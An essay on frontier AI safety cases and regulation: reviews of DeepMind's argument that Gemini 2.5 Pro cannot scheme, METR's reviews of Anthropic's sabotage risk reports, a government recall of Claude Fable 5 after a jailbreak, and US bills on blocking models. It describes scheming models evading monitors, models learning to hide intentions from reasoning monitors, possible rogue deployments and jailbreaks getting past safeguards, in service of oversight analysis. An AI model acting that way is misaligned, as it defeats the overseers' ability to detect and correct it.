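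Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured much the same skill, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. This makes the results much weaker evidence that the model lacks awareness. Suppose a model is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test if it lacks awareness as it is if it has it, and that both possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that it lacks awareness by 1.5¹¹, or about 86, making that 99% likely. Three would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, making it only 77% likely.

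The reviewers did not publish such numbers because they thought any figures would be too subjective. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

### What the reviewers could not establish

Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The company does not appear to have published a reply.

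The reviewers spent much of their time working out what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm large enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm it means. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

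The reviewers also could not tell which system the case covered. DeepMind said it was about "internal deployment", but that could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not specify which tools the model would have or who would supervise it. The reviewers wrote their own description of such a system, with eleven parts, including memory, tools, monitoring software and human supervisors. By their account, DeepMind had tested only one part, the language model itself.

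It was unclear whether anyone had relied on the case when deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The document DeepMind published about the model cites the case, but the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. How harshly to judge the case depends partly on how it was used, because the reviewers applied the standards of a release decision, under which a missing list of hazards is a serious fault. The omission would matter much less in a research paper meant to try out a method.

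DeepMind limited its safety case to "immediate successors" released within four months, but gave no measurable sign of when the case would stop being valid. If the four months began at publication, they ended about seven months before the review appeared. Even a review that started on the day of publication would have taken three of those months. DeepMind also had commercial reasons to improve the abilities that the case said were missing, since an AI agent that understands its circumstances is more useful.

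Barrett and colleagues also found the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for publishing the tests. Most developers publish much less of their reasoning. The reviewers said the gaps in the case reflected the state of the whole field. DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters in their written list, so its openness made the review considerably easier.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

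The most telling defeater concerns claim 1. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" to show that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no examples, only a short paragraph about how companies have historically supervised their staff.

They offered two examples against it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. The companies changed important systems, and their ordinary controls failed to prevent the damage.

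If ordinary oversight can miss an accidental change that costs $2 billion, it might also miss a deliberate one. A model with access to a similar system might then need far less stealth than claim 1 assumes.

Only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, because Knight's losses were less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that companies make huge numbers of changes and a few will go badly wrong by chance, whereas a scheming model has to find a damaging change and get it accepted. That probably takes some stealth, but there is little reason to think it takes as much stealth as the most skilled people have.

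The examples also don't challenge claims 2 and 4. If severe harm requires situational awareness and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none, the conclusion still follows. But DeepMind would lose its safety margin. With the earlier figures, the chance of a mistake would rise from 1% to at least 10%, and the safety case would depend entirely on the eleven awareness tests.

The reviewers challenged that half of the argument separately. A company may tell a model about its surroundings during ordinary work, or give it more access than it needs, so the model may not have to work out its circumstances. DeepMind's tests mostly covered single sessions, so they could have missed awareness that builds up over many sessions.

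### What more access revealed

The reviewers of DeepMind's case worked mainly from published papers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has seen much more material when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

For its first review, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR read an uncensored draft and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned training pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model punished in training for what it writes there may learn to leave those signs out. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and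 revised parts of its report. Someone with only the published report could not have caught this.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. In March 2026, after asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions, it reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence less convincing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks as "uncertain" Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests.

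METR also objected to the main evidence on how much the model could do by itself, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

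A report by Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. In May 2026 METR agreed, but it found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this" and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else (METR, 2026). METR's own tests helped to persuade it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

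Anthropic had met a burden of production by giving METR something to assess. If Anthropic had also borne the burden of persuasion, and METR had been a judge limited to the report, Anthropic would probably have lost even though it was right. Some of the evidence that reassured METR also would not have existed before release. In its March review, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

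### Can readers trust the reviewers?

More access creates a different problem, because readers can't see what the reviewers saw. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and disclose that the cuts mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

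SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's reasoning in public, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that models covered by the August report might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

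Anthropic also had the right to veto some of the reviews, including Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It made no cuts to that review, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR has since become one of the evaluators with employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

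### How to make the arguments stronger

Several critics want developers to offer more than test results. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare frontier AI with aerospace, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a successful test is only one part of the argument. They argue that AI developers mostly finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and call it safe if they find none. They warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision.

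For a scheming model, evidence from earlier stages might include how the developer chose its training methods and whether those choices made the model's reasoning harder to read. METR's question about training pressure shows how useful such evidence can be. Barrett and colleagues would add evidence about the company itself, such as how it controls updates and who can overrule a commercial decision. CrowdStrike's update is a good reason to ask about update controls, because a safety case for one version of a product proves little about the next.

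The aerospace comparison is limited because aircraft engineers know a great deal about which designs fail and why, while nobody has comparable knowledge about which training methods produce a model that schemes. A careful record of those methods would therefore make a safety case easier to check, but not necessarily convincing.

The executives who approve a release may also not understand the argument for it. Developers are under pressure to move quickly and can use AI to write documents that look coherent. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers should have to show that they understand the safety case. An executive would explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, and state what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

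They tried this out on an imaginary robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its software, with DeepMind's safety case as one part of the manufacturer's own. The exercise led them to change the system and the argument for its safety, which suggests it was more than a formality. But they designed the tests of understanding and didn't give them to anyone, so it's unclear how well the tests would work. They also found that developers don't currently supply safety cases that customers could use in this way. A robot manufacturer would have to justify a model it can't examine, like an employer that buys a hiring tool.

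### Can developers still argue that a model is incapable?

Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. By mid-2026, METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This doesn't show that they could cause severe harm, but it makes it much less safe to assume that such models can't act covertly at all.

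Tests are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, and a test can't provide one if the model gets close to the maximum score.

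Developers can still make narrower claims. They may be able to show that a model can't do a particular task, or that it can't cause severe harm when its access is limited and it is closely monitored. The latter is largely a control argument. DeepMind's case already depended on one, since claim 1 assumes effective human oversight, but it included no evidence of how well that oversight worked. Developers will need that evidence as claims 3 and 4 become harder to defend. Any claim about a model's abilities should also have an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate it sooner.

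Reviewers need to work quickly when the claims in a safety case soon expire. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends placing evaluators inside companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising concerns. Evaluators who already know the systems would not have to spend three months finding out what a safety case covers.

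### Who can reject a safety case?

DeepMind wrote the argument, chose the tests and set the pass marks. It listed ten serious doubts but still concluded that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Even a developer that does all of this honestly can accept its own argument too easily.

Barrett and colleagues deliberately took the opposite position and tried to show that the system was not safe. They found several of the main problems on a first reading. They wrote that they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information first if they had been working closely with DeepMind.

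The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no power to insist on an answer, and METR can't stop a release either. An official or licensed verifier with that power could return a weak case or allow only a narrower use of the model. A strict reviewer might also have held back Opus 4.6 over a poor survey when the risk was in fact very low. Considering evidence from outside the developer's report, as METR did, could make such mistakes less likely. Without a reviewer who has that power, the developer decides how much an objection matters. Anthropic revised its reports after METR criticized them, while DeepMind could leave its review unanswered and go on releasing models.

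## Blocking a frontier model in the United States: who must prove the danger

Unlike the outside reviewers of Anthropic's and DeepMind's work, the US government can stop a release. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models without having to prove to anyone that they were dangerous.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

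On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that applying them to people who merely use an AI model was unprecedented and raised doubts about whether the law allows it.

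### What evidence the government gave

Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the order gave no details of the national security concern. Officials had only verbally described their evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon used prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

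That is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Officials had learned that somebody could get past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, and a few minor flaws don't show the method's limits. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. But it also expected that someone would eventually find one.

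No published standard specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work.

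No court appears to have ruled on the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### What Anthropic had to do to get its models back

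Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials three days after the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

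On June 26 the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments that included giving the government earlier access to some future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

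Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement describes a licensing decision. In practice, Anthropic had the burden of persuasion and had to meet an unpublished standard.

It is also unclear what persuaded the department. Anthropic would not have needed a new classifier if the comparison with other models had been enough. If the classifier was enough, promises about future models had little to do with the danger from this model.

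The department had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Attackers could have used a serious jailbreak within hours, and officials may know things about hacking that they can't publish. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of these models, a recoverable loss. But officials who can switch off a product without giving reasons can also use that power to get concessions unrelated to safety. Anthropic's objection to the standard was also fair. No developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a new model.

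Anthropic nevertheless accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process. Congress already had a draft of such a law.

### The FRONTIER Act lets a model stay on sale after a poor assessment

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its strictest duties would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

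The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of several kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack or an escape from human control.

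This test differs from the fixed limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed for safety cases, because a more useful model may be more dangerous. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the yearly chance of disaster is below

$20 billion / $1,000 billion = 2%

Taken literally, the definition would let a model with benefits of $200 billion pass with a chance of up to 20%, though a sensible verifier would surely reject that. The department could require something stricter when it writes the rules for assessments.

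The developer has a heavy burden of production. It must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier must report any limits on that access. The verifier sends a report to the department and the developer at least every six months. If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to explain in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether those steps are adequate. The developer must send this opinion to the department and publish a redacted version of the original report.

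Section 5, which contains these rules, does not require a developer to stop selling a model that fails. The penalties, up to $1 million a day, are for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the department. A developer could reply that it intends to do nothing, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, file the opinion on time and keep selling the model.

There are two possible exceptions. The bill directs the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though it is unclear whether these would bind developers or only verifiers. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a developer committed in its framework to withhold a failing model, a court could enforce that commitment.

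A developer also doesn't need a verifier's approval before releasing a model. It could launch one just after an assessment and sell it for almost six months before the next regular report, unless the department asked for an extra report.

The verifier has a reason to report its doubts, because it can lose its licence if a model it has verified later falls short. To keep the licence, it must show that it had identified the problem and that the developer had ignored good advice, so verifiers bear a burden of proof too. Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, a licensed verifier could insist on an answer, but it still couldn't reject the model.

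### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then suspend or restrict it, though the Secretary doesn't have to wait for a referral and can act against smaller frontier developers too. The FRONTIER Act sets out this procedure:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary decision that the risk is imminent. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days.
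2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and must share all the information behind the order.
3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, based on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington.

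A single final order could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 135 days (45 + 90). The bill sets no limit on renewals. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except to hear claims that the law is unconstitutional.

At the hearing, the Secretary bears "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The Secretary also makes the decision, so the department only has to persuade itself, even though the wording seems to place a burden of persuasion on the government. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". A court might adopt the meaning used in federal contracting rules, where the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

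The court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. It reviews whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, and doesn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. If respected experts disagree, the Secretary will usually win.

Anthropic would still have been better off under this procedure in June. The Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and notify Congress within three days. The order would also have expired unless the Secretary renewed it.

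The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this procedure as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The President would have to follow it too. But an administration might avoid it by citing a lesser danger. Amazon's report showed a few minor flaws, and officials could still have used export controls by saying they were worried about ordinary hacking. The developer would then have to convince a court that this wasn't the real reason.

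### Anthropic's draft makes Commerce persuade a judge

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its proposals "sensible policies", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, so the main difference is who decides and on what evidence.

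*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a frontier model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

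This puts the burden of persuasion on the government. If the department and the developer presented equally convincing evidence, the department would lose, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would probably win.

The draft also requires more of the government than Anthropic's earlier proposal did. In a policy framework it has promoted since June, the company said governments should be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A risk can be significant without being imminent, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon over two years might fit the framework's wording, yet the court might be unable to block it under the draft.

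### What the critics objected to

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A judge would presumably consider the second harm anyway, since the case is about a possible disaster. But a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed only the harms it wanted the court to weigh.

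The quality of the evidence would also suffer. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The developer could choose and pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The department might then have to prove its case with reports from evaluators who had commercial reasons not to investigate thoroughly.

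Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the transparency laws in California and New York. Any stronger rule would then need another act of Congress. But he thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

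Critics also suspect self-interest. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from an unpredictable administration that has targeted it. That is plausible, and it makes the draft less convincing as a safety measure. But the June order is also decent evidence for Anthropic's argument, because it showed that officials could shut down a model over an unexplained concern and that the company had no practical way to make them justify it.

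### Anthropic's defence and the changes it promised

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse. He also accepted that too strict a standard would stop the government from acting when it had to.

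Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also noted that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the delay, though the government would still have to show the judge some evidence.

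The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz wants a formal process that developers can quickly challenge in court, and Cimino wants courts to act fast in an emergency. A law could let the Secretary issue a short provisional order, as the FRONTIER Act does, and then require the department to persuade a judge who owes it no deference.

Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section that overrides state laws to make clear that states can still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came from California law. He was less specific about the burden of proof for blocking a model, and offered only to continue the discussion.

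Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This is hard to reconcile with *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), which says the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the draft would not prevent another order like the one in June, and a department that expected to lose in court could use export controls instead.

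By early December 2026, no House committee appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft.

### One inconclusive case under all three procedures

Suppose a company called Norland releases a model, and an evaluator reports that the model shut down a simulated power grid in 6 of 200 trials. The same attack on a real grid would cause $10 billion in damage. But the simulation left out some defences that real grids have, and experts disagree about whether those would stop the model. Nobody is willing to test it on a real grid. A fair-minded judge who heard all the evidence would put the chance that the attack works at 40%.

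| Procedure | Who has to persuade whom | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as in June 2026 | Norland has to persuade the Commerce Department | It stays off the market until the department is satisfied |
| FRONTIER Act | The department has to satisfy itself, then show a court that it acted reasonably | The department can probably keep it off the market, but may choose not to |
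| Anthropic's draft | The department has to persuade a court | It stays on the market |

Under export controls, the government wins because Norland can't prove that the attack would fail. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator's report alone would not block the model. If the Secretary acted, the trials would probably count as adequate evidence, and a court would probably accept a well-explained final order. But a Secretary who agreed that the chance was only 40% might hesitate to make the written finding. Under Anthropic's draft, Norland wins if the court applies the usual civil standard, because a 40% chance does not meet "more likely than not".

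Whether that is the right result depends on what a suspension costs. Suppose keeping the model off the market for 90 days would cost Norland and its customers $2 billion, and would prevent an attack that someone would otherwise attempt in that time. Suspending it is worthwhile if the chance that the attack works is above

$2 billion / $10 billion = 20%

At a 40% probability, the expected damage is $4 billion, and Anthropic's draft would wrongly allow the model on the market. At 10%, the expected damage is only $1 billion, so the draft would be right to allow the model and the export-control procedure would be wrong to block it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could be allowed or blocked in either case, depending on the Secretary's judgment and honesty.

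The department might still win under Anthropic's draft by arguing that a 40% chance of losing $10 billion is itself a foreseeable risk. Both bills require an imminent risk, not proof that a disaster will happen, so a judge could agree. Norland would reply that the department has to prove the model can carry out the attack. The FRONTIER Act requires a "material" risk but doesn't define the word, so courts would have to decide how likely a disaster must be. Their answer could matter as much as who bears the burden.
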